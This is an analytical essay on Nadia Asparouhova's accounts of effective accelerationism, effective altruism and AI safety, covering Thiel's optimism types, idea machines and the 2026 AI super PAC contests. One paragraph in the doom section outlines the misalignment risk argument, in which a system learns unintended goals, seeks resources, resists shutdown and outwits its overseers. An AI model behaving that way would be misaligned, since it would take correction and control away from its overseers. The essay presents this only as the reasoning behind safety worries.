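# Nadia Asparouhova on effective accelerationism and the ideological camps of the tech industry

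## Who is Nadia Asparouhova, and what do her essays assume the reader knows?

Nadia Asparouhova is a writer and independent researcher who studies how people in the American technology industry think about power, money and public life. She first became known, as Nadia Eghbal, for five years of work on open source software, the freely shared code that much of the internet runs on. In the report *Roads and Bridges* she argued that this code is public infrastructure and needs maintenance, and in the book *Working in Public* she described how its developers work now. In the early 2020s she noticed that tech people who used to build and fund startups were building movements and dealing with public institutions, and she then began studying what she calls the Silicon Valley ideology. Emergent Ventures, a grant program run by the economist Tyler Cowen, funded the start of the project, and in fall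 2024 she co-organized a seminar on the subject at the Sloan Foundation's offices. She has since written *Antimemetics*, a book on why some ideas resist spreading, and begun researching advanced meditation.

She writes as an insider who has worked at the software company GitHub and the newsletter company Substack. She also writes about some of her funders. Cowen co-founded one of the movements she covers, and Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic venture of Google's former chief Eric Schmidt, appears in her work as a promising model. In the essay *Idea machines* (2022) she calls herself an optimist and says she is not an effective altruist. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Nadia Asparouhova* (2022) she said that most writing on philanthropy is hostile to wealth and that she does not feel "wealth critical at all." Readers can therefore expect sympathy for founders and engineers, and little scrutiny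 of them. Her evidence on AI comes mostly from posts, podcasts and essays, so her work is more useful for learning what tech people believe about AI than for judging whether they are right.

Her main essay on the AI dispute is *Tech Strikes Back* (2024), published in the magazine The New Atlantis. It briefly describes several movements and one borrowed theory, but a newcomer needs a fuller account of each.

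### Effective altruism and AI safety

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. It grew up around Oxford University from about 2009. *What is effective altruism?*, the movement's own introduction, claims that some charities help 100 or even 1,000 times as many people as others with the same resources. It estimates that insecticide-treated bednets save a child's life for about $5,500 on average, while governments in rich countries will typically spend over $1 million to save a life. Effective altruists therefore look for problems that are large, solvable and neglected, which has led them to malaria, factory farming, pandemics and AI.

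AI safety is the field that studies and tries to reduce the risks of advanced AI, including human extinction. Its central technical problem is alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what people intend, even when the system is more capable than they are. Some of this work is older than EA. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, co-founded by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, turned to these risks in 2005, and people who shared the worry later gathered on LessWrong, a forum for "rationalists," who try to reason clearly and without bias. EA brought the field money and recruits, and people it inspired helped start alignment teams at the AI labs DeepMind and OpenAI and joined the computer scientist Stuart Russell in founding a research center at Berkeley.

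Effective altruists and people who work on AI safety overlap a great deal, but plenty of effective altruists work on malaria, and people can worry about AI without joining EA. Asparouhova also describes AI safety too narrowly, as concerned with "the risks of developing AI too quickly." Alignment would be a problem at any speed, though the speed of development determines how long people have to solve it.

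### Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc (pronounced "ee-ack"), is an online movement that wants technology, especially AI, developed faster. The name is a jab at effective altruism. A pseudonymous Twitter user, "Beff Jezos," announced it in May 2022 as a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere," and later admitted that the announcement was partly a joke. Several people replied asking what e/acc was. In December 2023 Forbes identified Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a theoretical physicist by training who had worked on machine learning at a large tech company and then, as Fortune (2023) reported, founded the AI hardware startup Extropic. Asparouhova names one other founder, who goes by "Bayeslord." They call people who want to slow technology down "decels," short for decelerationists.

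In July 2022, Beff Jezos and bayeslord set out the doctrine behind the jokes in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a series of short points that begins with physics. The physicist Jeremy England has proposed that matter with a steady outside source of energy tends to rearrange itself into forms that absorb and use that energy better. Jezos and bayeslord conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into entropy (roughly, disorder). In their account, evolution is a special case of this principle, because living things capture and use energy this way and do more of it by copying themselves. They treat intelligence as the same process on a shorter timescale, since a creature that can spot patterns finds resources sooner.

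The founders treat companies and states as "meta-organisms" that compete for resources, and argue that a capitalist economy shifts resources toward the ones that are useful to civilization as a whole. On this view capitalism is itself a form of intelligence, an idea they trace to Nick Land, the philosopher behind an older accelerationism. They argue that regulators cannot match it because they see only part of a chaotic system, model it crudely, and pass any corruption at the top down to everything below. In their version of a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher, the average fitness of a population changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness within it. They conclude that regulation slows adaptation by reducing variety, and that the free market should work out what to do with a new technology such as AI. All this serves what they call the "will of the universe," a drift toward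 larger and smarter civilizations. The *Notes* profess "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate," since minds may have to leave human bodies behind to reach the stars.

The borrowed science carries less than the founders load onto it. The word "exponentially" goes back to a result by the physicist Gavin Crooks on systems pushed out of equilibrium:

P(process) / P(reverse process) = exp(W / kT)

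Here W is the work the process dissipates, T the temperature and k a constant. The formula compares a process with its own reversal and does not rank all possible futures by how much energy they burn. Fisher's theorem describes selection among many competitors, most of which can fail without destroying the others. AI safety researchers worry about a different case, in which a civilization makes one fatal mistake with AI and no population is left to adapt.

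Even a perfect understanding of physics would not settle what people should want. A reader illustrated this in a comment on the *Notes* with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer on the grounds that the universe wills her nutrients back into the soil.

In *Tech Strikes Back*, Asparouhova leaves out nearly all of this, including the thermodynamics and the post-human minds, and treats e/acc as a shift of mood among people who build things. That may well be fair to the investors and company founders who added "e/acc" to their profiles, since probably few of them did so because of the statistical physics. But someone who knew the movement only through her essays would be startled by what its founders wrote.

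### Thiel's four attitudes to the future

Asparouhova distinguishes between kinds of optimists using an idea from Peter Thiel, the PayPal co-founder and investor. In *Zero to One* (2014), Thiel and Blake Masters separate two questions that people usually treat as one: whether you expect the future to be better or worse, and whether you think it has a definite shape that you can understand and work on.

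A definite optimist expects a better future and has a plan for building it. In a talk described in Fortune's *Peter Thiel and the definite future* (2011), Thiel gave the America of the 1950s and 60s as an example. An indefinite optimist also expects a better future but doesn't know how it will come about, and so makes no particular plans. The book's example is the baby boomers, who grew so used to effortless progress that they felt entitled to it. A definite pessimist expects bad times and prepares for them, as the book says China's leaders do. An indefinite pessimist expects a bleak future but doesn't know what to do about it, and so tries to enjoy the time before it arrives. The book explains Europe's long vacations this way.

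These descriptions of whole continents are caricatures, but the distinction still holds. Asparouhova uses it to say that the startup founders of the 2010s were indefinite optimists, who assumed that adding a layer of software would improve any industry, and that the groups that came after them have actual plans.

E/acc doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. Its founders ask people to trust the market to adapt by itself, which resembles the indefinite optimist's position as Thiel and Masters describe it, that the future can get better without a plan because evolution does. Asparouhova partly concedes the point when she writes that e/acc "may not offer the roadmap that definite optimists need."

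### How an idea machine works

*Idea machines* came out in the same month as the e/acc announcement and takes EA as its main example. Asparouhova defines an idea machine as a network of thinkers, operators and funders, organized around an ideology, that turns ideas into outcomes.

First, a movement needs an ideology distinctive enough to spread and attract people. EA's ideology has roots in rationalism and in utilitarianism, the ethical theory that judges actions by the total well-being they produce. The people it attracts form a community and develop ideas together, which in EA's case happened at Oxford and on LessWrong. Eventually the community settles on an agenda for putting the ideology into practice. Without one, Asparouhova says, they are just a group of like-minded people. EA's agenda is its list of cause areas, which members have argued over for years at conferences and on the EA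 Forum.

Money comes next. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna became EA's major funders in the early 2010s, after meeting Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell. They also helped incubate Open Philanthropy, which became a large grantmaker. The money lets operators run the projects that produce results, while "scene builders" recruit newcomers and keep the community going. Either group may set up support organizations, such as the career adviser 80,000 Hours. Asparouhova admires how easily a newcomer to EA can find something to do, from giving away part of a salary to starting an organization. She repeats a common complaint that EA has trouble attracting people with operational talent.

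She distinguishes all this from a movement in the ordinary sense, which has one specific goal and winds down if it achieves it. Her example is the campaign to build more housing. The model can also be used to check which parts a group is missing. In 2022, progress studies, a community devoted to speeding up innovation, had a philosophy and members but barely an agenda.

EA fits every part of Asparouhova's model, but she describes EA as the blueprint, so the fit doesn't test the model. The model treats money only as fuel, leaving out where it came from and what happens to everyone else when a funder is disgraced. In May 2022 Asparouhova wrote that the crypto billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried had "breathed new life into the machine." Six months later his exchange, FTX, collapsed, and a jury eventually convicted him of fraud. In December 2022 she told Patel that Bankman-Fried and EA's whole way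 of thinking belonged with the Wall Street elite. She had drawn a similar connection before the collapse, in a footnote to *Idea machines* that called EA "genetically more similar to McKinsey," the management consultancy. So she didn't invent the view in response to the scandal, though it sounds like a convenient way to distance tech from it.

### Her objection to effective altruism

It bothers Asparouhova that there is only one effective altruism (EA), since nobody would be content with a single startup or a single news channel. She sees philanthropy as a privately funded marketplace of ideas for public goods. Such marketplaces contain many approaches because people want different worlds. Taken literally, she argues, EA implies that there is an objectively best way to help and that people can discover it, which would make complex social problems "a finite, solvable game." If people's visions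 of the world differ, no single school of thought can solve such problems for everyone.

She also uses the scholar Peter Frumkin's distinction between a gift's instrumental value (what it achieves) and its expressive value (what the giver expresses by making it). A donor who sends money wherever GiveWell recommends gives up the expressive value, and in her view might as well pay more tax. She expects EA to keep its members and continue growing, but never to dominate, because it is too morally opinionated.

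Effective altruists can reply that she is attacking a claim they don't make. In *Effective Altruism is a Question (not an ideology)*, Helen Toner (2014) had argued years earlier that EA is the question of how to do the most good with the resources available, and that its favored causes are "best guesses, not core ideas." Toner, who later sat on OpenAI's board, warned members against thinking they had found the way to fix the world, and listed things nobody knew how to do, such as weighing research into cures against treating patients now. In *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill says the definition does not try to describe "a fundamental aspect of morality." An effective altruist can also keep a separate budget for the local theater.

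This answers Asparouhova's complaint about a "One True Approach", but asking how to do the *most* good still assumes that one can compare the value of a bednet with that of a concert hall. A commenter on Toner's post listed commitments that come with the question, including impartiality and a willingness to compare all options. Toner agreed and said a rewritten post would include them. So EA combines a question with a method, and a person can reasonably decline the method, as Asparouhova does. "I don't even know what good means," she told Ben Yeoh in the Then Do Better interview *Nadia Asparouhova* (2022), adding that she was "sort of pro pluralism" and mostly wanted more people to experiment.

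Her comparison with startups is flawed, however, because charities don't depend on the people they serve for money. A charity that does nobody any good can therefore carry on for decades, whereas a startup that makes something nobody wants runs out of customers. Philanthropy needs another way to expose failures, and research like GiveWell's, which compares what different charities achieve per dollar, is an obvious candidate. Asparouhova accepts that some ways of running a philanthropic project are better than others, so if she wants many experiments, somebody will have to compare the results.

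## Why does she think effective accelerationism arose, and what does she think it is for?

In her New Atlantis essay, Asparouhova traces e/acc to the years when the public lost its enthusiasm for tech, a change that affected the entire industry. The movement's declared enemies are AI safety and effective altruism, but many people who adopted the label don't work on AI, so a dispute about AI can't fully explain why the movement arose.

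### The origin story

Her account starts with the startup founders of the 2010s, whom she calls indefinite optimists. Eric Ries's book *The Lean Startup* taught them to keep adjusting a product to customers' feedback, and they pitched investors on ideas like "Uber for trucking." They took on health care and farming without knowing much about either, and many of their companies failed.

Patrick McConlogue, a programmer in New York, is her example of the same attitude outside business. In 2013 he offered a homeless man named Leo a choice between $100 and a laptop with three JavaScript books and an hour of coding lessons a day. Leo chose the lessons, and the two of them built a ridesharing app. Two years later Leo was still homeless and had stopped coding, overwhelmed by the attention. One man's good deed is weak evidence about an industry, but it illustrates her point, because McConlogue had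 planned the lessons but not how they would lead to a home for Leo.

Meanwhile, people were getting angry about rising rents and about what social media did to attention and politics. Tech workers dismissed this anger until the 2016 election, when Donald Trump won and legislators partly blamed tech companies for it. The Obama administration, which had been friendly to the industry, left office. Asparouhova says the industry then lost its sense of identity. Some people tried to make tech more responsible and others went into politics or policy, but many stayed at large companies and felt bad about working there.

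E/acc began among engineers like these. Guillaume Verdon was still working at a large tech company when he opened the Beff Jezos account. Early in the pandemic, he and a handful of others began talking late at night on Twitter Spaces, a voice-chat service where they could complain under false names without getting in trouble at work. Verdon later quit, sold his car, moved in with his parents, took out a loan for his startup and bought $100,000 worth of computer chips. He has said that a "mind virus" in big companies made engineers hate themselves, and that he wanted "an ideology where the engineers and builders are heroes."

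Then ChatGPT came out, and in March 2023 more than a thousand people, many of them AI technologists, signed an open letter asking labs to pause work on the most powerful systems. E/accs had only just stopped apologizing for being in tech, and now their own colleagues were calling for the industry to restrain itself. In Asparouhova's account, AI safety became their main enemy because it looked like the backlash against tech coming from inside the industry.

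The timing partly supports her account. Verdon announced e/acc half a year before ChatGPT, so panic about AI regulation can't have created the movement, though it surely helped it spread. Her evidence about motives is weaker because it comes largely from the founders, and the founders of any movement would like to be seen as talented people whom a bureaucracy was crushing. She was also on friendly terms with them, and appeared with the co-founder Bayeslord on an episode of the podcast Upstream, *Bayeslord and Nadia Asparouhova on Effective Accelerationism* (2024).

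Marc Andreessen, the venture capitalist who became e/acc's most famous supporter, gave a different reason. In March 2023, according to diyhpl.us' transcript *Twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), he called himself an "un-ironic accelerationist" and said that society's main problem over the past fifty years had not been too much change. He wanted more technology and economic growth. Someone could accept this argument about stagnation without ever having felt ashamed of working in tech.

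### A mirror without a plan

Asparouhova calls e/acc a "cultural mirror," meaning that it reflects a change of mood among many groups of builders and doesn't prescribe what they should do. Verdon's own term is a "meta philosophy." A speaker in the Twitter conversation with Andreessen similarly said that e/acc had named something many people already believed. By January 2025 Asparouhova had gone further, saying in an interview for Marketplace's *Trump's election syncs up with tech backlash against gloom and guilt* (2025) that e/acc is "not really a coherent ideology" and is more like an umbrella term for several subcultures.

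Some supporters of e/acc disagree with part of her account. In *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*, the investor Joe Lonsdale agrees that Verdon started e/acc as a "cultural counterforce" to pessimism, but he also calls it "a cohesive framework." Both descriptions could be right, since his may fit the founders, who wrote down a doctrine, while hers fits the many people who merely liked the slogan.

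Asparouhova defends the founders against the charge of recklessness. Her best evidence is a post in which Bayeslord said he never again wanted to see anyone claim that e/acc opposes work on alignment. "On the contrary, we think reliability engineering is valuable work," he wrote, and added that he wanted "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose." The post does refute the claim that e/accs want nobody working on alignment, but it endorses only part of that work. "Reliability engineering" suggests making a product do its job dependably, while the people he was mocking worry about a system that is smarter than its makers and reliably works against them. It's also hard to know what the founders would align such a system to, since they profess no special loyalty to biological life in their own tenets.

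A bigger problem with the essay is that Asparouhova praises the new generation in tech for having concrete plans, but gives a prominent role to a movement that she herself says has no agenda. She quotes with approval an e/acc post whose author tells people to build something hard, whatever it is, and promises that "Existence will take care of the rest." That line is a good example of what Thiel calls indefinite optimism.

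Her main example of the change from indefinite to definite doesn't support her claim well. She picks Sidewalk Labs to represent the old era. It was an "urban innovation" company owned by Google's parent, and it promoted a development in Toronto with sensors and touchscreens to show residents their energy use. The project never materialized. Her example from the new era is GrowSF, a political action committee that tech workers founded in San Francisco, which wants homeless shelters, subway tunnels, bike lanes and competent politicians. GrowSF may well be the better idea, but Sidewalk Labs also had a very definite vision, since it proposed particular machines for a particular city. GrowSF differs mainly in that its aims are more ordinary and its founders were willing to do politics.

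She could reply that morale is useful even without instructions. People with plans for nuclear reactors need investors, recruits and the nerve to begin, all of which are easier to find when people in the industry aren't ashamed of it. She seems to believe roughly this, since she says that the new science startups and policy groups are not all connected with e/acc but "grew from the same psychological place." If so, e/acc is a symptom of the change she admires and may not have caused any of it. She names no reactor, tunnel or law that exists because of e/acc, and one of the efforts she praises, Tyler Cowen and Patrick Collison's call for a science of progress, came out three years before Verdon's announcement.

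### Is e/acc an idea machine?

Asparouhova's model of an idea machine is a way to judge whether a movement can get things done. She doesn't apply it to e/acc in the essay, so what follows is an inference from her model rather than her own conclusion.

By Asparouhova's own standard, e/acc was only a group of like-minded people in early 2024. It had the first element of her model, an ideology distinctive enough to attract some people and infuriate others. It also had a community, whose members worked out their ideas in late-night audio chats, on podcasts and in a newsletter. But it lacked the other elements. The nearest thing to an agenda was "just build." Effective altruism offered newcomers a list of causes and an organization that gave career advice, while e/acc offered them little to do beyond changing their display name. Andreessen and Garry Tan, the president of the startup incubator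 Y Combinator, lent the movement their fame, but Asparouhova mentions no fund for e/acc projects and no organization running any.

An e/acc might answer that the market is the machine, with startups as the operators, venture capitalists as the funders, and anyone who founds a rocket company carrying out the agenda. But then e/acc gets credit for everything the tech industry builds, including what the industry would have built without e/acc.

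### The argument for two camps

Asparouhova made a second, more political case for e/acc in spring 2024, when she answered questions from James Pethokoukis, who writes the pro-growth newsletter *Faster, Please!* In PicoBlog's *A Quick Q&A on the 'effective accelerationism' (e/acc) movement*, she advises readers to pay less attention to the movement's aphorisms and more to its "political function."

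Asparouhova thinks that people, left alone, will lean toward caution, because technology is unfamiliar and frightening and most people who hear somebody shout that a machine is dangerous will take their hands off it. She sees e/acc as "overcorrecting" toward optimism and learning by doing, so that society doesn't go too far toward stopping everything. She regards e/accs and AI safety people as two strong camps whose dispute has to go through the democratic process, with voters and policymakers hearing both and working out what is best. Without e/acc, she says, "they'd only see the cautious perspective."

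That last claim is hard to believe. Some of the richest companies in the world were selling AI in 2024, so they had good reason to speak well of it and didn't need a pseudonymous physicist to do it for them. In her own New Atlantis essay, she describes AI founders traveling to Washington to meet policymakers, one of them to show the "positive and pragmatic side of AI."

Overcorrection is a strange thing to want from people whose job is to inform the public. Suppose an honest estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10 percent, the safety camp says so, and the accelerationists say zero to balance things out. A voter who splits the difference ends up at 5 percent, which is too low. If the safety camp is exaggerating, splitting the difference brings the voter closer to the truth. So the argument for overcorrection works only if there is too much caution to begin with, which is what the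 two camps disagree about. Lawyers in a trial exaggerate too, but they have to show each other their evidence, and a judge can stop them from making things up.

It also isn't clear that the founders were overcorrecting on purpose. She describes a function that e/acc could serve without their intending it. A reader who discounts the aphorisms as overcorrection may therefore be discounting things that Verdon and Bayeslord sincerely believe. In *Why E/Acc Feels Psychopathic*, Clarke, who says he would pick the accelerationists over the doomers "every time", still thinks the public has noticed something real. He argues that a technology as powerful as AI will kill people even if it turns out well, as gunpowder and ships did, and that cheering it on without mentioning those deaths sounds unhinged. A commenter under his essay thought this too kind, and said the philosophy itself was psychopathic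 because it came from Nick Land.

Other critics object to the number of camps. Molly White, who writes about the crypto and tech industries, says in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* that the AI debate has "far more than two sides." She argues that effective altruists and e/accs both assume superhuman AI is close, and that while they fight about whether it will kill or save everyone, nobody talks about biased algorithms, badly paid data workers or artists' rights. In *The Singularity is Nigh!*, a 2023 essay for The Economist, Henry Farrell compares the dispute to a schism between two sects. He cites, among other evidence, Britain's AI summit that year, where the main program covered extinction and AI's great promise, while most other questions were left to a side event called the AI Fringe. The technologist Rachel Coldicutt then had to organize a "Fringe of the Fringe" to discuss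 issues such as power and transparency.

This is a good objection to the two-camps argument. Asparouhova wants citizens to judge between informed perspectives, but she gives them only two, both from the tech world. White and Farrell are less convincing when they treat powerful AI as a fantasy that distracts from real problems. AI has improved so much since 2023 that it makes little sense to dismiss the prospect because science-fiction writers thought of it first. People can also worry about biased algorithms and extinction at the same time.

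White thinks e/acc is greed with "a thin philosophical veneer," and asks where the billionaires are who adopted one of these philosophies and concluded that their fortunes were indefensible. Andreessen's 2023 "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" describes slowing AI down as a form of murder, but White thinks he mostly wants to return to the days when nobody criticized founders. Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023), written from the older accelerationist tradition, likewise dismisses e/acc as rebranded market optimism. Farrell sees e/acc as a religion. He counts 113 uses of "we believe" in Andreessen's manifesto and compares it to the Nicene Creed. In *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, Maréchal (2026) makes a similar complaint about the faith in coming superintelligence, and says that it is no longer confined to the fringes of tech.

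Neither theory shows that e/acc is mistaken, because people who profit from a belief or merely recite it can still be right. The charge of greed also fits Andreessen better than it fits an engineer with an anonymous account, or Verdon when he was living with his parents, though Verdon now runs an AI hardware company and stands to gain a lot from acceleration. White and Asparouhova agree that e/acc grew out of the public's turn against tech and the industry's wish to feel admired again. They differ over whether tech deserved the criticism, though Asparouhova never really argues that it didn't.

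### What became of it

In the week of Trump's second inauguration, Asparouhova told Marketplace that the label had "probably peaked last year." She didn't count this as a failure, because she thought the confidence e/acc stood for had spread through the whole industry and tech at last had "a seat at the table" in government. This fits her theory of e/acc as a mirror, since the industry would no longer need one after adopting that confidence, but the label would also have declined if it had simply gone out of fashion.

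The founders of e/acc and their patrons kept promoting it. In August 2025, the podcast episode *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen* (Andreessen and Ellis, 2025) still covered its roots in thermodynamics. In 2026, Verdon argued for e/acc in a documentary interview, which the physicist Steve Hsu posted in *Beff Jezos and effective accelerationism*. Clarke reports that when a residency for people who make videos about the dangers of AI opened for applications, Verdon called such projects "psyop factories" and "evil." This is less civil than the democratic process Asparouhova had in mind.

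By then the serious fight had moved to super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited money on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes two networks of them. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with around $100 million. It supports light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws, and its biggest donors include Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz, at $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First supports stronger safeguards and has significant backing from the AI company Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million, and that the company gave millions more to an associated nonprofit on condition that the money not go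 to elections.

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats in the 2026 midterms. According to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), AI companies, executives and investors gave a total of more than $180 million to super PACs and to groups that hide their donors.

The largest fight was a Democratic primary in New York City. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on the safety of the most advanced AI models. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, by Stan's figures, while Sledge counts $21.3 million in all. The accelerationist money, if that is the right name for it, helped to defeat Bores, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and talks about AI in much the same way.

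In the general election, Leading the Future mostly kept to safe seats. The most its side spent on a close race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". Most of the Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races also lost. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that crypto and AI super PACs together had backed the losing side in nine of the first twelve competitive races to be called. Most of that money came from crypto, so the result is weaker evidence about AI money than the headline suggests.

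In outline this looks like the contest Asparouhova hoped for, with one organized camp for speed, another for caution, and voters in between. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) quotes Bores himself as saying the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI." But much of the money on both sides came from people who build AI or invest in it. And although Andreessen connects Leading the Future to e/acc, its program is ordinary industry lobbying. In terms of the idea machine, the missing funders, operators and agenda were now in place, but the lobbying did not need the ideology.

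The public also did more than listen to the two camps. Asparouhova had guessed in 2024 that most Americans were "probably disengaged with any notion of progress whatsoever," but on election day in 2026 voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that anger about data centers helped the Democrats win Congress. In *The AI Election* (2026), Tech Oversight, a campaign group that wanted the Democrats to win, counted 136 federal and state races with advertisements about holding tech to account, compared with two such advertisements between 2020 and 2024. Most of the 2026 advertisements tied big tech companies and data centers to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington. Neither the e/accs nor the AI safety camp had made those subjects central to their dispute.

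## How does she describe AI safety and the people called doomers, and is she right?

Asparouhova sees e/acc as a reaction to an odd development in 2023, when many of the people who build AI began telling the public that it might be dangerous. Her explanation of why they did so is the weakest part of her work on AI, and some of the best evidence against it comes from her earlier writing.

### Makers who worry

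In her New Atlantis essay, Asparouhova calls AI "a rare domain" in which technologists are cautious about their own power "before any demonstrable harm has been done." She cites the March 2023 pause letter and a May 2023 statement in which leaders at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind warned of a "risk of extinction from AI."

Asparouhova bases her account of how technological revolutions usually unfold on the scholar Carlota Perez's 2002 book *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital*, which covers technologies including railways, electricity, cars and computing. In Asparouhova's summary, a revolution begins with a breakthrough that hardly anyone notices. Technologists see its potential and build on it for decades. Then financiers take over, the public gets excited, and a bubble inflates and bursts. Society reflects on the technology and absorbs it into ordinary life only after the crash.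 She infers that technologists are usually advocates, and adds that programmers once fought American export rules that treated cryptographic code as a munition. She says some technologists are "skipping ahead" to the reflection with AI.

Perez's cycle can't support much of this, because it describes how money and public enthusiasm follow a technology over about fifty years, which has little to do with what inventors fear. Nobody seriously thought that a railway might kill everyone, either. Molecular biology is a better comparison because molecular biologists could imagine causing a catastrophe.

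In the early 1970s, biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumors in rodents into a bacterium whose relatives live in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after colleagues objected. In July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on the riskiest experiments, and they complied. The following February, about 150 people met at the Asilomar conference center in California. They agreed to resume most of the work but to use stricter containment for more dangerous experiments, although gene splicing had not made anybody ill.

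So the makers of a technology had paused over a danger that nobody had yet seen. Asparouhova said only that this was rare, and she may be right, but it's less mysterious than she suggests. Asilomar also gives accelerationists an argument, since the feared epidemics never came and officials relaxed the rules within a few years. But that pause lasted only about seven months, and the AI letter produced none. Biologists learned that most of the work was safe by doing it under containment.

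Her chronology is also inaccurate. She says the people who worried about AI before ChatGPT "just weren't the ones driving its development." But Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* points out that the "doomer" canon inspired Sam Altman to found OpenAI.

### Why technologists turned cautious

Asparouhova suggests three possible motives for technologists' caution about AI. The big labs may be cautious for strategic reasons. Some onlookers suspect them of wanting regulations that suit them, and their leaders had seen what happened to social media executives who were brash with politicians. Other technologists may like turning messy social problems into formal ones. She calls calculating AI's risks and designing schemes to govern it a form of "nerd sniping," or distracting a clever person with an irresistible puzzle. Or perhaps technologists subconsciously wanted regulation because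 it proved that they mattered, at a time when venture funding had crashed and the golden age of software startups was over.

Some of this is probably true. A company that already employs lawyers and safety staff can comply with rules that would put a smaller rival out of business. But Yudkowsky's institute turned to AI risk in 2005, when there were no AI regulators to influence, and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, who signed the pause letter, is a university professor with no chatbot to protect from competitors. The other motives fit e/acc at least as well. Its founders derived the merits of capitalism from thermodynamics, which is a fairly extreme way to formalize a social problem, and Verdon said outright that he wanted engineers to be heroes.

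AI could be dangerous even if all three explanations are right. The essay explains why someone might enjoy believing in AI risk, but it doesn't give the reasons people have for thinking the risk is real.

The argument is roughly that companies are trying to build systems more capable than people at nearly everything, and they're making fast progress. Engineers train such a system by rewarding behavior that scores well, rather than writing its goals line by line, and it can score well while learning to pursue something they never intended. Whatever it pursues, it will usually do better if it has more resources and nobody switches it off. If it can also outwit the people in charge of it, they may not get a chance to correct the mistake. Each of these steps is plausible, though none is certain.

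The most serious objection is that nobody can know enough to say how likely AI doom is. *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It's a Constructive Dialogue!* is a 2024 debate on this point between Jason Crawford, who founded the progress organization The Roots of Progress, and Clara Collier, the editor of the magazine Asterisk. Crawford says people in his movement tend to refuse to put a probability on doom because there are too many unknowns. He notes that future dangers are hard to rank, since the philosopher Nick Bostrom once thought the world might need advanced AI sooner to protect it from self-replicating nanotechnology. Collier admits that the numbers can give a false sense of rigor, but replies that most of the arguments are about how existing technology might perform over the next few years or decades. Calling that unknowable is itself a strong claim. And if Crawford were right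 that nobody can estimate the danger, that would be a strange reason for everyone to hurry up.

Asparouhova has a decent defense for her silence about all this, since she is explaining why a belief spread, and a historian can do that without deciding whether it is true. The arguments for AI risk had been online for well over a decade before most startup founders took much interest, so the arguments alone can't explain why they became interested in 2023, and fashion and career incentives presumably helped.

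But the obvious explanation for the timing is that people changed their minds when ChatGPT made powerful AI look much closer. Asparouhova also takes a side, calling the worry a "moral panic" and the change of mood that e/acc signals "long overdue." That change is overdue only if people were wrong to worry.

Other cultural critics sort the same people differently. The philosopher Émile Torres, the subject of Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), thinks doomers and accelerationists belong to the same futuristic faith. That might also be right, but it wouldn't show whether AI systems will do what people want.

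### "Doomer industries"

Asparouhova had written about the subject in more detail in *Mapping out the tribes of climate* (2022), published on her website the day OpenAI released ChatGPT. In an addendum, she defines a "doomer industry" as the "talent ecosystem" that forms around a perceived threat to civilization that seems to take priority over any other work. Her examples include climate, AI safety, biosecurity, misinformation and population decline. She says climate and AI safety have a "mind-virus quality" that global poverty and education lack.

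She compared the forums, blog posts and institutions of climate and AI safety, and found that people in both believe in a disaster with vague details and no clear date. Both fields sit next to a profitable business, which can pay workers well or supply people who have made their money and want a second career. Both also give people plenty to philosophize about, which attracts journalists and then more talent and funding. She also noticed that people put both catastrophes about thirty years away. She suggests that a disaster ten years away would invite doubt and require immediate action, and one fifty years away would feel too remote, but one thirty years away could affect every working adult.

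The point about money is good because it helps explain why a programmer who wants to do good might find AI safety more attractive than malaria. The thirty-year theory has not held up well, though. If people kept the date conveniently distant for psychological reasons, they should have kept doing so, but many AI researchers have since moved their forecasts to within a few years. A danger can also be real when its date is uncertain, as with the next big earthquake in California.

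The main part of the climate essay contradicts the way she later talked about AI safety. She started with the idea that climate work attracted "doomer" types, but dropped it after reading hundreds of thousands of words and talking to people in the field. She titled one section "People who work in doomer industries aren't doomers!" People working on climate seemed quite optimistic to her, and she asks why anyone would take such a job if they thought there was no hope. She quotes Anders Sandberg, a researcher on global catastrophes, who recalled a conversation in which the two people working on existential risk were "pretty optimistic" while everyone else was gloomy.

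She identified seven climate tribes and used "doomers" only for the one that had given up. She never published a similar map of AI safety. Yudkowsky might well count as a doomer in that sense, because his half-joking April Fool's post, which she quotes, says that humanity won't solve alignment and should try to die with a little more dignity. But many of his colleagues are still trying to solve it.

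### Are they pessimists?

By 2024 Asparouhova was less generous. In the interview that PicoBlog reposted, she said she was disappointed by technologists she calls "definite pessimists," a term from Thiel's scheme. She says they believe the future will be bad and spend their talents preventing an apocalypse "instead of imagining what the future could be."

This description is confused. A person who was sure that the future would be bad would prepare for it rather than try to prevent it. Someone who works on alignment typically believes that things may go badly unless people do that work, and that it has some chance of succeeding. That is closer to definite optimism than anything in e/acc, because it includes a plan.

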